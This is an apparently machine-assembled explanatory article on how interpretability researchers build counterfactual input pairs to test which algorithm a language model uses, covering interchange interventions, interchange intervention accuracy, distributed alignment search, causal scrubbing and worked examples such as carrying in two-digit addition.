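# Counterfactual Datasets for Testing How a Language Model Solves a Task

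## How can a pair of inputs show how a model solves a task?

A language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. Researchers with access to the network can inspect every number inside it while it runs, but the numbers aren't labeled with what they represent. For example, the model does millions or billions of multiplications to get from the prompt "17 + 25 =" to the answer "42", and none of them is marked as "the carry". Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to describe this computation as an algorithm a person can follow. Much of their evidence comes from counterfactual datasets, which are collections of paired inputs that differ in a controlled way.

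Each counterfactual pair consists of two prompts, a base input and a counterfactual input. The researcher runs the model on both, copies part of its internal state from the counterfactual run into the base run, and checks whether the answer to the base input changes as a proposed algorithm predicts. Related datasets change the task rather than the model's internal state. They include "what if" questions and familiar tasks with an altered rule, such as addition in base 9, where a remembered answer is wrong. Researchers use both kinds of dataset because a correct answer is weak evidence of how the model reached it.

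### Why a right answer does not reveal the method

Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, imagine a small network that takes three numbers from 0 to 9 and always returns the correct sum. The network may add the first two numbers and then the third, add the last two and then the first, or look up the sum in a stored table of all one thousand cases. All three methods give the same output for every possible input, so the network's answers can't show which one it uses. A Stanford AI Lab walk-through of the same example starts from this problem.

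Hierarchical equality, a puzzle from developmental psychology, is an example with less arithmetic. The input is two pairs of objects, and the correct output is "true" if both pairs match or neither does. A A B B is true, A B C D is true, and A B C C is false. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) describes three algorithms that solve the puzzle perfectly. The first checks whether the left pair matches, checks whether the right pair matches, and compares the two results. The second checks only the left pair in advance and leaves everything else to the final step. The third only stores the first object in advance and makes all the comparisons in the final step.

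A language model may also use a shortcut, a rule that gives right answers on the usual test items without the computation the task is meant to require. Suppose every sum in a test resembles 12 + 25, where no column reaches ten. A model that adds each column separately and never carries will get full marks. Better test items would expose this shortcut, and counterfactual reasoning tasks and altered-rule tasks are designed to provide such items. But no test item can separate methods that give the same answer to every input, so to tell those apart a researcher has to examine what the model computes between input and output.

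### Three standards for "as a human would"

People often ask whether a model solves a task the way a human would, which can mean at least three things. They are usually distinguished using the neuroscientist David Marr's terms. Marr separated the problem a system solves (the computational level), the representations and steps it uses to solve it (the algorithmic level), and the physical parts that carry out those steps (the implementation level). *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) applies these levels to language models and sorts the available research methods by level.

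The weakest standard is giving the same answers. An ordinary accuracy score measures this, and the equality puzzle shows how much it leaves undecided.

A stricter standard requires the model to make the same pattern of errors as people. Cognitive psychologists have long inferred mental processes from mistakes, because a mistake often shows which step went wrong. Ku and colleagues collect cases where language models' errors resemble people's and cases where they don't. When researchers asked GPT-4, a model from 2023, to count the letters in a list, it was right 97% of the time if the answer was 30 and 17% of the time if the answer was 29, presumably because 30 is more common in written text. This gap is hard to explain if GPT-4 was counting one by one. However, GPT-4's probability judgements broke the rules of probability in much the same way as people's do, and language models, like people,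 are more likely to accept an argument as valid when its conclusion is believable.

Counterfactual pairs address the strictest of the three standards, which is whether the model uses the same intermediate variables. For example, they can test whether the model computes a carry and whether its answer depends on that carry. Matching errors would not settle this, since a network trained on human writing could learn human mistakes from the text without sharing the process behind them. The claim here is about the trained model. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) notes that earlier writers who applied Marr's levels to machine learning often used "algorithm" to mean the training procedure, and argues that researchers can now study the algorithm the trained network runs.

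In most of this literature, the "human" method is an algorithm that the researcher wrote down and nobody measured in people. Geiger and colleagues wrote in 2021 that a person "might follow" their three-number procedure, and in their 2023 paper they asked whether a network computes the two equalities "as we might hypothesize humans do". Their hypothesis about the equality puzzle does match a view widely held in cognitive science. For two-digit addition, schools teach carrying, but an adult doing 17 + 25 mentally may well take 17 + 20 and then add 5. So a model that passes the test agrees with the written algorithm, but finding out whether people use that algorithm requires evidence from people. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) also warn in *MIB*, a benchmark for comparing interpretability methods, that the concepts a language model uses on a task may be unrelated to the ones a person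 uses.

### Three meanings of "counterfactual"

The word "counterfactual" is a frequent source of confusion, because researchers apply it to three different things.

The word "counterfactual" can refer to an input. If the base input is 17 + 25, its counterfactual input may be 30 + 47. This input is counterfactual only in relation to the base, because it is what the prompt might have been instead. Nothing about 30 + 47 is itself contrary to fact, and the model answers it like any other sum.

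"Counterfactual" can also describe an internal state. When a researcher copies part of the model's internal state from one run into another, the result is a mixture that neither prompt produced and that perhaps no prompt would produce. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) is about such artificial states.

"Counterfactual" can also describe a kind of question. "The match was rained off; would the home side have won if it had stayed dry?" is a counterfactual reasoning task. The model has to reason about a case that did not happen, and nobody changes its internals. Below, "counterfactual" on its own always refers to the input, and the other two senses get their full names.

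### How the swap works

A language model splits its prompt into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or numbers, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a hidden vector, which is a list of numbers, for each token position. In BERT, an early language model that Geiger and colleagues examined in 2023, each vector has 768 numbers. Later layers compute from these vectors, so changing one can affect everything computed from it, including the answer.

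On the other side of the comparison stands the high-level causal model. This is the hypothesised algorithm, written as named variables and rules that compute each from the others. For two-digit addition Mueller and colleagues use the school method, which needs four rules:

- The carry is 1 if the two ones digits add up to 10 or more, and 0 otherwise.
- The ones digit of the answer is the last digit of that same sum.
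- The tens part of the answer is the sum of the two tens digits and the carry.
- The answer is the tens part followed by the ones digit.

(Mueller and colleagues write "greater than 10" in their rule for the carry, which would leave out the carry in 5 + 5.) The carry is a causal variable, an intermediate quantity that other quantities depend on. The model is causal because one can set a variable to a chosen value and let the remaining rules run as before.

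The test that connects the two sides is the interchange intervention. It goes as follows:

1. Run the language model on the counterfactual input and record the hidden vector, or some part of it, at a chosen layer and token position.
2. Run the language model on the base input as far as that layer.
3. Overwrite the same part of the hidden vector with the recorded values.
4. Let the remaining layers run and read off the answer.
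5. Make the corresponding swap in the high-level causal model, forcing the variable to the value it takes on the counterfactual input, and compare the two answers.

Many papers use the broader term "activation patching", which covers any replacement of internal state during a run, including replacement with zeros, random noise or an average over many prompts. An interchange intervention takes its replacement from a run on a real counterfactual input. Mueller and colleagues report the usual argument for preferring it, which is that the researcher always swaps in values that the model actually produces on some prompt.

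Researchers can look for the carry with a probe, a small classifier trained to read a quantity off a hidden vector, but the model may not use what the probe finds. Overwriting the vector tests whether it does. In the 2021 paper, Geiger and colleagues construct a network in which a probe finds information that plays no part in producing the output. They also compare the two methods on a BERT model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Probes found the relation between two noun phrases at nearly all the positions examined, but swapping showed that only a few of those positions affected the answer through that relation.

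In 2018, Giulianelli and colleagues intervened on the internals of language models while studying how they track grammatical agreement. In 2020, Vig and colleagues used interventions to trace how a prompt's effect travels through a model's components, and Geiger, Richardson and Potts used the swap between two inputs to study how a model handles negation and word meaning. In 2021, Geiger and colleagues turned the swap into a general method and gave a formal account of when an algorithm counts as a faithful simplification of a network.

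### A worked example: 17 + 25 and 30 + 47

Mueller and colleagues illustrate the test with the base input 17 + 25 and the counterfactual input 30 + 47. The high-level causal model gives the following values for each sum, and for the base sum with the carry from the counterfactual sum.

| | 17 + 25 | 30 + 47 | 17 + 25 with the carry from 30 + 47 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of the ones digits | 7 + 5 = 12 | 0 + 7 = 7 | 7 + 5 = 12 |
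| Carry | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Ones digit of the answer | 2 | 7 | 2 |
| Tens part of the answer | 1 + 2 + 1 = 4 | 3 + 4 + 0 = 7 | 1 + 2 + 0 = 3 |
| Answer | 42 | 77 | 32 |

The prediction is 32, the answer to the base input without the carry. This prediction is useful because 32 is not the correct answer to either input. The model will output 42 if the swap has no effect, and 77 if the swap transfers the whole of the other sum. To output 32, it has to keep the base input's digits and lose only the extra ten.

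The same pair separates several other possibilities. Whatever the copied material really contains, the rules of addition determine what should come out.

| Material that the swap really moved | Predicted output |
|---|---|
| Nothing that affects the answer | 42 |
| The carry alone | 32 |
| The ones digit of the answer alone | 47 |
| The carry and the ones digit of the answer | 37 |
| The tens digit of the answer alone | 72 |
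| The first number (30 replaces 17) | 55 |
| The second number (47 replaces 25) | 64 |
| The whole answer | 77 |

No two of these numbers coincide, which is a property of this pair and not of pairs in general. A single 32 is still thin evidence, since a disturbed model can stumble on any number. It takes many pairs to make a case. (The pair also works in reverse. With 30 + 47 as the base and the carry from 17 + 25, the prediction is 87.)

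An output of 77 may show only where the model holds its finished answer, even though the swap had a large and orderly effect. At the last layer, the hidden vector at the prompt's last token must contain the answer, because the model is about to print its answer from that vector. Copying the whole vector will therefore produce 77 whether the model carried, consulted a memorised table or guessed, so the result gives no information about the steps that led to the answer. An output of 64 can be similarly uninformative. In an early layer, the hidden vector at the second number may hold little more than the number itself, so copying it amounts to retyping the prompt as 17 + 47.

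A different counterfactual input, 18 + 36, has the answer 54 and also a carry of 1. Swapping the carry replaces a 1 with a 1, so the school method still predicts 42. A model that uses the carry will print 42, but so will a model that has no carry, and so will any model if the researcher swaps a part of the vector that has no effect on the output. A pass on this pair therefore cannot show that the model uses the carry. The pair can still serve as a check on side effects, because an output of 54 would show that the swap transferred the whole answer.

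Geiger and colleagues built this requirement into the method in 2021. They call a pair impactful if the intervention changes the output that the high-level causal model predicts, and they want any claim to rest on at least some impactful pairs. Of the hundred combinations of two ones digits, 45 produce a carry, so two sums chosen at random have different carries only about half the time. In the other half, an intervention that did nothing would still agree with the school method. For the same reason, *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) uses pairs of four-digit sums in which the incoming carry differs and only one digit of the answer should change.

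### Interchange intervention accuracy

To sum up the result over a whole dataset, researchers report the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of pairs on which the altered language model gives the answer that the high-level causal model predicts:

$$
\mathrm{IIA} = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{(b,c)\in D} \mathbf{1}\big[\, N_{X\leftarrow c}(b) = H_{X\leftarrow c}(b) \,\big]
$$

Here $D$ is the set of pairs, $b$ is a base input and $c$ is its counterfactual input. $H_{X\leftarrow c}(b)$ is the high-level causal model's answer on $b$ when the variable $X$ takes the value it has on $c$. In the example, this answer is 32. $N_{X\leftarrow c}(b)$ is the neural network's answer on $b$ when the part of its hidden state that supposedly holds $X$ takes its values from the run on $c$. The bracket equals 1 if the two answers agree and 0 otherwise. If they agree on 150 pairs out of 200, the IIA is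 0.75.

IIA generalises ordinary accuracy. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Abstraction*, point out that if the base input and the counterfactual input are always the same prompt, the swap changes nothing and IIA equals accuracy on the task. When the two inputs differ, IIA also tests whether the model's output after the swap matches what the proposed method predicts. Mueller and colleagues discard every pair in which the model gets either input wrong before the swap, so that the score tests the proposed method only on problems the model can already solve.

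*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) describes this style of research as "what-then-where" because the researcher first decides what the algorithm might be, then searches for where the network might carry it out. A perfect score on every variable means that each intervention on the algorithm has a counterpart in the network with the same effect. Few real networks come near that, so the graded score matters. A low score may mean either that the network does not use the algorithm, or that it does but the researcher swapped the wrong part.

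### Distributed alignment search

A toy network in a 2023 paper by Geiger and colleagues shows that the second possibility matters. The network computes the logical "and" of two inputs, each 0 for false or 1 for true. Its hidden vector has two entries, and the network outputs "true" if their sum exceeds 1.8. The obvious hypothesis is that one entry stores the first input and the other stores the second.

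In one example, the base input is (0, 1), for which the right answer is false, and the counterfactual input is (1, 1). Replacing the base's first input with the counterfactual's gives (1, 1), so the answer should become true. The hidden vector is (−0.34, 0.94) for the base input and (0.60, 1.28) for the counterfactual. Copying the first entry of the counterfactual vector into the base vector gives (0.60, 0.94). These entries sum to 1.54, which is below the threshold, so the network outputs false and the test fails, even though the network answers all four possible inputs correctly.

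This happens because the network's weights rotated the two inputs by 20 degrees before storing them, so each entry of the hidden vector contains some of both. After rotating the hidden vectors back by 20 degrees, the base is (0, 1) and the counterfactual is (1, 1). Replacing the base's first entry with the counterfactual's and rotating the result forward again gives a hidden vector of (0.60, 1.28). Its sum is 1.88, and the network outputs true. The hidden vector therefore does store the variable, but in a direction that doesn't line up with either entry.

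Distributed alignment search (DAS) looks for such directions automatically. It applies a rotation to the hidden vector, swaps some of the rotated coordinates, and rotates back. With one counterfactual input and one causal variable, the altered hidden vector is

$$
h_{\text{new}} = R^{-1}\Big( \mathrm{Proj}_{\text{rest}}(R\,h_b) + \mathrm{Proj}_{X}(R\,h_c) \Big)
$$

where $h_b$ and $h_c$ are the hidden vectors from the base run and the counterfactual run, and $R$ is the rotation. $\mathrm{Proj}_X$ keeps the coordinates assigned to the variable $X$ and sets the others to zero. $\mathrm{Proj}_{\text{rest}}$ does the opposite. The first term therefore preserves everything about the base input except the variable in question, and the second term fills the gap from the counterfactual input. The coordinates assigned to $X$ span a subspace, a set of directions within the larger space of possible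 hidden vectors. In the addition example, the hope is that this subspace holds the carry and that the digits of 17 and 25 lie outside it.

To find $R$, the researcher freezes the language model's weights and assembles pairs whose labels come from the high-level causal model. The label for the pair above is 32. Gradient descent, the standard procedure for training neural networks, then adjusts the rotation until the swaps produce the labels as often as possible. The researcher chooses the size of the subspace in advance, though newer variants learn it as well. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026), which applies the method to how models keep track of a person's pronouns, trains the size together with the rotation.

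Geiger and colleagues trained a small network until it solved the equality puzzle perfectly, then used DAS to test it against all three algorithms. For the algorithm that computes both equalities, DAS reached an IIA of up to 1.00, while the best swap of whole groups of neurons reached 0.73. For the algorithm that stores the first object and does everything at the end, DAS never scored above 0.55, where chance is 0.5. The algorithm that computes only the left equality scored up to 0.99, as expected if the network computes both. These scores come from the pairs used to train the rotation, which inflates them somewhat, but the gap between the first two algorithms is large, even though they give the same answers on every input.

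### Two comparisons

An IIA score for DAS is hard to read in isolation, and researchers usually set it beside two simpler swaps at the same location.

One control is to swap a random subspace of the same size. Any replacement disturbs the model to some degree, and some pairs will give the predicted output only because their carries were equal. The random swap shows how often the prediction comes true by chance. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) uses it as a floor on the tasks of Mueller and colleagues. The sizes must match because a random subspace with $k$ of the $d$ dimensions carries, on average, a fraction $k/d$ of the squared difference between the two hidden vectors. That fraction is less than half a percent with 16 dimensions out of 4,096, but it rises to half when half of the dimensions are swapped, and even a random swap may then have a large effect on the output.

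The random subspace is not trained, so it cannot control for the search itself. To do that, Geiger and colleagues ran DAS on a network with random weights, which performed at chance on the equality puzzle. The search failed in small networks, but the score began to rise when they made the hidden layer orders of magnitude larger than the input.

The other comparison is to swap the whole hidden vector, which moves the carry, if it is there, along with everything else stored in the same place. If this works as well as swapping the trained subspace, the experiment has found a location but isolated nothing within it. The gap between the two scores depends on what else is stored in the same location as the variable. Mueller and colleagues tested Gemma-2 2B, a small model from Google, on multiple-choice questions. Their two variables were the letter of the correct answer and its position among the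 four choices. For the letter, which is the finished answer, the whole-vector swap reached 100% at its best layer and DAS reached 97%. For the position, where the model has to take the position from one prompt and the letter from the other, the whole-vector swap reached 77% and DAS reached 93%.

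## How are counterfactual pairs built?

The pair 17 + 25 and 30 + 47 is useful because each value a swap might copy leads to a different output. Many pairs are less informative. If the counterfactual input is 12 + 20, which has no carry, moving its carry value into 17 + 25 should give 32. But copying the full answer to 12 + 20, or only its tens digit, would also give 32. A model could therefore output 32 on this pair without using a carry.

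### Listing the rival explanations

Researchers can avoid such pairs by working out the predictions before they run the model. They start from the algorithm under test and list other explanations that could be mistaken for it, including the trivial ones that the swap does nothing, copies the finished answer, or copies one of the inputs. The procedure then has four steps.

1. Write each explanation as a rule that takes a pair and returns the output expected after the swap.
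2. Generate many candidate pairs and compute every prediction for each of them.
3. Keep the pairs on which the tested algorithm's prediction differs from its rivals' predictions.
4. If no single pair separates the algorithm from all its rivals, combine pairs that each rule out some of them.

The last step matters when a task has few possible outputs. The hierarchical equality puzzle has only two, so distinguishing four explanations takes two counterfactual pairs. Both pairs below use the base input A A B C, whose output is false because the first two letters match but the last two don't. The last four columns give the expected output if the swap moves what the column heading names.

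| Counterfactual input | Nothing | Finished answer | First object | Whether the left pair matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D E F F | false | false | true | true |
| D D E E | false | true | true | false |

If the swap moves the left equality, the outputs should be true and then false, and no other column has that pattern. With D D E E, the tested algorithm predicts no change because the left two objects match in both inputs. This counterfactual pair is still worth keeping because, unlike the one with D E F F, it rules out the possibility that the swap moves the first object.

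### Nick and John

In natural-language tasks, researchers usually can't compute the answer from digits, so they have to control the wording of each pair carefully. A much-studied example is "When Nick and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should continue with "Nick". The model has to find the name that occurs only once. It could do this by tracking which name is repeated (John) or where that name first appeared (second of the two).

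In MIB, Mueller and colleagues list eight variants of a sentence about Nick and John. Three changes, each either made or not, are enough to produce eight variants: reversing the order of the first two names, changing which of them is repeated, and replacing both names with new ones. The table shows four of these counterfactual inputs for the sentence above. Its last column gives the expected output if the swap moves only the position of the repeated name.

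| Names at the start | Repeated name | Its position | Correct answer | Expected output after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| John and Nick | John | first | Nick | John |
| Nick and John | Nick | first | John | John |
| John and Nick | Nick | second | John | Nick |
| Anna and Luke | Anna | first | Luke | John |

The first row is the most informative because "Nick" is the right answer to both prompts, yet the swap should make the model say "John". In the second row, copying either the position or the finished answer would give "John", so the pair can't distinguish the two explanations. Using new names fixes this, because copying the answer would give "Luke", while copying the position would still give "John".

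The identity of the repeated name is harder to test. In MIB's high-level causal model, swapping the identity alone weakens the preference for the right name but never reverses it, so no pair can change the predicted answer. In *Programmable Semantic Interventions*, Paolo Muratore and Mackenzie Mathis found that making no intervention on GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI, scored an IIA of 100% for the name's identity, compared with 33.3% for its position. Mueller and colleagues therefore use the gap between the language model's scores for the two names. Their metric is the squared difference between that gap after the swap and the gap that the high-level causal model prescribes.

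### Position and letter in multiple-choice questions

The multiple-choice task in MIB has a similar ambiguity. One question states that coconuts are brown, asks what color they are, and lists four colors labeled X, C, P and A. Brown is the second option, so the answer is C. A swap might transfer either the position of the right answer or its letter. Mueller and colleagues build three groups of pairs to find out which.

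| What differs in the counterfactual input | Its labels | Its correct option | Output if the position moves | Output if the letter moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position only | X, C, P, A | fourth | A | A |
| Letters only | K, B, Q, D | second | C | B |
| Both | K, B, Q, D | fourth | A | D |

When only the position differs, the two explanations agree, so a perfect score doesn't show which is right. When only the letters differ, swapping the position should leave the answer at C, as would a swap that has no effect. The three explanations give three different outputs only for pairs that change both the position and the letters. D also isn't among the options in the base input, so a model that outputs it must have got it from the other prompt.

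Muratore and Mathis broke down the scores by group for Gemma-2 2B, at one layer and token position. DAS scored 100% on pairs that changed only the position, 89.5% on those that changed only the letters, and 85.6% on those that changed both. Much of the 91.7% average therefore comes from pairs that cannot be used to distinguish the position from the letter. They also analyzed the pairs that changed both, including those the model got wrong. After the DAS swap, the model output the base input's letter at the new position in 77.3% of cases and the counterfactual input's own letter in 5.3%. After a swap of the whole hidden vector, these rates were 45.5% and 13.6%.

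### Pairs that should leave the answer alone

If every swap in a dataset should change the answer, a swap that replaces everything along with the intended variable still scores well as long as the resulting answer is right. Including pairs whose answer should stay the same lowers the score of such a swap. RAVEL, a dataset that Huang and colleagues built in 2024 and Mueller and colleagues included in MIB, uses these pairs systematically.

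RAVEL includes questions about three attributes of a city: its continent, country and language. Suppose the base input is about Nagoya, the counterfactual input is about Paris, and a swap is meant to change only the continent. If the base question is about Nagoya's continent, the answer should become Europe. If it is about the language, the answer should remain Japanese. In the test set, the base question is about the attribute the swap is meant to change in half of the pairs, and about another attribute in the rest.

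This balance affects the scores. In Gemma-2 2B, swapping the whole hidden vector to transfer the continent gave an average IIA of 48% across layers, while swapping a random subspace gave 61%. The random swap scores higher because it rarely changes the answer, and the unchanged answer is correct for at least half of the pairs. Its score exceeds 50% presumably because two cities often lie on the same continent. A researcher who saw only the 61% might mistake it for partial success.

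The balance in MIB's arithmetic pairs is less clear because the paper's description contradicts its example. Mueller and colleagues write that half of these pairs do not change the carry, but their example of such a pair is 17 + 75 with 11 + 71. The ones digits add up to 12 in the first sum and 2 in the second, so the carry falls from 1 to 0.

The random-subspace scores suggest that the example is right. If a random swap barely affects the model, the swap's score estimates the share of pairs with an unchanged answer. This estimate is exact on the multiple-choice questions, where the position stays the same in one of three equally weighted groups. Muratore and Mathis found that both a random swap and no swap scored 33.3% there. On the carry, a random swap scored 26% in both Gemma-2 2B and Meta's Llama-3.1 8B, and the best layer scored no higher than the average. If half the pairs kept the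 carry, the score should be at least 50%. It should be about 25% if half the pairs were built to change the carry and the rest were drawn at random, since two random sums have the same carry about half the time. This inference would fail if the random swaps also broke many answers, but then the scores would probably vary more across layers and models.

### Lining up the tokens

A swap copies a hidden vector from one token position to another, so the researcher has to know which positions correspond. If the model splits "17" into two tokens, the carry might be stored at the 7, at the equals sign or somewhere else. If "Nick" is one token and its replacement is three, every later word moves two positions, and copying by position number would put one word's vector in another word's place.

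Researchers match token positions across the two prompts in two ways. They can choose names and numbers that have the same number of tokens, so that the prompts line up throughout. Or they can define positions by their role, such as "the label of the correct option" or "the last token of the prompt", and find the right token in each prompt separately. MIB's multiple-choice task uses roles. The choice of position can affect the results. Muratore and Mathis found that early layers gave the best results at the answer's label and late layers at the last token.

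A letter preceded by a space is usually a different token from the same letter without one, so the expected answer must match what the model would print, including any space. Long answers are also a problem, because a sum such as 42 can take several tokens to write, and a model may start the answer correctly after the swap but finish it wrong. At one layer of Gemma-2 2B, the carry swap produced the expected sum in 46.3% of cases when the model wrote freely. The rate was 71.3% when Muratore and Mathis only checked which of two sums the model preferred, the one with the carry or the one without it. The lower rate includes failures to write out the answer, while the higher rate ignores every output except those two sums.

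### Filters and test splits

Mueller and colleagues drop prompts that the model answers wrongly, which left 383 of the 440 prompts in the multiple-choice training set for Gemma-2 2B and 360 for Qwen-2.5 0.5B. Because only correctly answered prompts remain, the results describe how the model works when it succeeds, and it may use a different method when it fails.

DAS learns its subspace from pairs, so the final score has to use new pairs. Splitting a list of pairs at random is often not enough. If "Nick" occurs in both halves, the search could find a direction that works for the names it has seen but has nothing to do with their position. A stricter test uses names that never occur in training. Repeated questions should also be excluded. For a set of natural science questions, Muratore and Mathis removed four test questions whose text also occurred in the training set, then formed 589 pairs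 from the remaining 1,178, using each question once.

### Causal scrubbing

For all the pairs so far, a researcher decided in advance which prompts belong together. *Causal Scrubbing*, from the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, instead uses the hypothesis about the network to determine which inputs the researcher may exchange. The dataset is an ordinary list of inputs, and the test draws a new partner for each input as it runs.

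One example is a small network that receives three numbers. According to the hypothesis, component A checks whether the first number is greater than 3, B checks whether the second is, and D outputs whether at least one check succeeded. The hypothesis doesn't involve the third number or another component, C. Two of the inputs are (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4).

If the hypothesis is right, A's output on (5, 6, 7) can be replaced with its output on (8, 0, 4), because the first number is greater than 3 in both. D's output can be replaced too, because at least one check succeeds in both. B's output can't be, because 6 is greater than 3 and 0 isn't. C's output can come from any input. The second and third numbers that feed into A can also come from any input, because A supposedly ignores them.

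The full procedure makes as many of these replacements as it can at the same time:

1. Pick a reference input at random and start from the network's output.
2. For each component that the hypothesis calls important, pick a random input on which the corresponding variable has the same value as on the current reference.
3. For the components it calls unimportant, pick a random input with no such condition.
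4. Treat each input picked in step 2 as the new reference for its component, and repeat the steps for everything that feeds into it, back to the input layer.
5. Run the network on this patchwork, and compare its performance over many such runs with its ordinary performance.

Performance here usually means loss, a measure of how far the network's predictions are from the right answers. A common way to report it is the share of the loss recovered:

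$$
\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{scrubbed}} - L_{\text{random}}}{L_{\text{model}} - L_{\text{random}}} \times 100\%
$$

$L_{\text{model}}$ is the network's ordinary loss, and $L_{\text{scrubbed}}$ is its loss after the replacements. $L_{\text{random}}$ is its loss after shuffling the right answers among the inputs, which makes those answers unrelated to the network's outputs. A score near 100% means the replacements barely changed the loss. The score can go above 100% or below zero, so it isn't a true percentage.

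An interchange intervention is most informative when the swap should change the answer. Causal scrubbing uses only swaps that should preserve the behavior, and it never compares the network's output with that of the hypothesised algorithm. It can therefore use pairs such as 17 + 25 and 18 + 36, which are weak evidence in an interchange intervention because their carries are equal. Causal scrubbing can still show that a researcher has misidentified where the network stores the carry. The true location is then treated as unimportant and receives activations from random sums, so the network starts to get answers wrong.

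Redwood Research also used the method on a small network that decides whether a string of brackets is balanced. Under the hypothesis, two attention heads (components that move information between token positions) check that the string starts with an opening bracket and has as many opening as closing brackets. A third head checks that no bracket closes before it has been opened. The strings `(())` and `())(` both pass the first check, so the first two heads' outputs can be swapped between them, but the third head's output can't, because the second string closes a bracket too early.

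Redwood Research use random replacements because, they argue, an unimportant component may need to produce values in its usual range, but it doesn't matter which input those values came from. Setting the component to zero instead can be misleading. Suppose a network normally depends on a certain component but has a backup that takes over when that component outputs zero. Setting the component to zero would leave performance intact, so the component would look useless. Replacing its values with those from another input would not activate the backup, so performance would drop.

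In *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues present causal scrubbing as a test of what information is present at every part of a model and how the model combines it. Two limits matter for dataset design. A vague hypothesis can pass easily because it permits few replacements. The test also depends only on which inputs a hypothesis treats as alike. For example, the claims that A checks for "greater than 3" and that it checks for "3 or less" sort the inputs into the same two groups, so they permit the same swaps at A. Redwood Research acknowledge that the test cannot eliminate every incorrect hypothesis.

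### How much the pairing contributes

Causal scrubbing doesn't use a fixed list of pairs but still needs a complete hypothesis. Muratore and Mathis asked how much of the list or the hypothesis is necessary to find a variable's subspace. Their method, Programmable Semantic Interventions (PSI), replaces the high-level causal model with a list of the answers the variable can produce and a rule for which answer a swap should produce. For the position of the right answer, the list is the four labels in order, and the rule is that the base input should take on the counterfactual input's position.

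PSI pairs the prompts at random and takes the training target from the model's output probabilities, without using the correct answers. If the model puts 70% of its probability on the second label of the counterfactual input and 5% on each of the other three, the target after the swap gives the base input's labels the same proportions, rescaled to add up to one. The base input's second label therefore gets 82%.

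Muratore and Mathis tested what a curated dataset adds by separately varying which prompts were paired in training and whether the target was the model's own answer or the correct answer after the swap. They did this at one layer of Gemma-2 2B, for the position variable in MIB's multiple-choice questions.

| Pairing during training | Training target | IIA (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MIB's own pairs | Correct answer | 91.40 |
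| MIB's pairs, shuffled | Correct answer | 90.06 |
| MIB's own pairs | Model's own answer | 89.94 |
| MIB's pairs, shuffled | Model's own answer | 89.87 |
| Random pairs from 108 prompts | Model's own answer | 84.24 |
| Random pairs from all 383 usable prompts | Model's own answer | 90.84 |

Shuffling the pairs lowered the score by 0.07 points with the model's own answers as targets and by 1.34 points with correct answers. Taking the counterfactual inputs from a narrower pool, the 108 prompts that MIB uses as base inputs, lowered it by 5.63 points. The curated dataset therefore helped mainly because its counterfactual inputs were varied, and a larger random pool made up for the loss.

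The small differences deserve little weight. The test has 122 pairs, so each pair is worth about 0.8 points. The gap of 0.07 is well below one pair, the gap of 1.34 is less than two pairs, and the gap of 5.63 is about seven. All the figures are averages of three training runs at a single site.

Muratore and Mathis shuffled only the pairs from which the method learned its subspace, and scored every version on MIB's designed test pairs. The result shows that a search can find the position variable from random pairs, but not that random pairs are adequate for testing the claim. Position is also easy to pair at random, since two random questions will have the right answer in different places about three times out of four. A designed list may matter more for a variable that rarely changes between two random prompts.

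With PSI, the researcher sometimes still has to specify the task. For the carry in 47 + 28, the researcher must list 75 and 65 as the possible answers, which requires knowing what a carry does. PSI also depends on the model concentrating its probability on a few answers. On RAVEL, where Gemma-2 2B often spread its probability over many places and languages, PSI did worse than DAS on every attribute.

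### Changing the labels after training

A subspace that works on new pairs might still depend on some feature that all the pairs share. In the multiple-choice experiments, every option had an uppercase letter as its label. Muratore and Mathis therefore tested the trained subspaces, unchanged, on options labeled with lowercase letters or digits.

With lowercase letters in both prompts, every trained subspace reached 100%. When only the counterfactual input had digits, the model's answer to the base input followed the counterfactual's position in 92.4–95.8% of cases. That fell to 45.3–49.3% when the base input had digits, although Gemma-2 2B answered 95% of digit-labeled questions correctly. The score without intervention is about 33% on these pairs, so little of the effect remained.

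Muratore and Mathis conclude that the subspace stores the position in a form independent of the counterfactual input's labels, and that the model doesn't rely on this subspace alone when it answers digit-labeled questions. Without the digit-labeled base inputs, the subspace would have looked like the model's general way of storing an answer's position. DAS with the same training budget showed the same asymmetry, so it is unlikely to be specific to PSI.

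### Correct answers or the model's own answers

A high-level causal model predicts the correct answer for the swapped variable, which is a reasonable target as long as the language model answers correctly. When the language model gets a question wrong, the correct answer describes the task but not what the language model computed. Filtering out these questions hides the difference between the two.

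Muratore and Mathis used grade-school science questions from ARC, a public multiple-choice test. Nobody could write a short algorithm that answers these questions. They trained on 2,241 questions without filtering them, and Gemma-2 2B answered 79.7% of these correctly. They compared four training targets: the model's full distribution over the four options, its top choice at the same probability with the remainder split evenly among the other options, its top choice alone, and the correct answer (the "gold label"). They then measured how often the model's answer to the base input became the answer it had given to the counterfactual input.

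| Training target | All 589 pairs (%) | 111 pairs with a wrong answer to the counterfactual input (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Full distribution | 94.8 | 85.9 |
| Top choice with its confidence | 95.2 | 84.7 |
| Top choice alone | 92.9 | 79.3 |
| Gold label | 92.4 | 72.1 |
| No swap | 25.6 | 30.6 |

Across all pairs, the targets differed by less than three points. On pairs where the model answered the counterfactual input incorrectly, the full distribution scored almost 14 points higher than the gold label. The gold-label score varied by several points between training runs, so the exact gap is uncertain. Most of the advantage came from preserving the model's confidence. Gemma-2 2B gave its top choice an average probability of only 78% even on questions it answered correctly, so a target of 100% misrepresents the model's state on those questions too.

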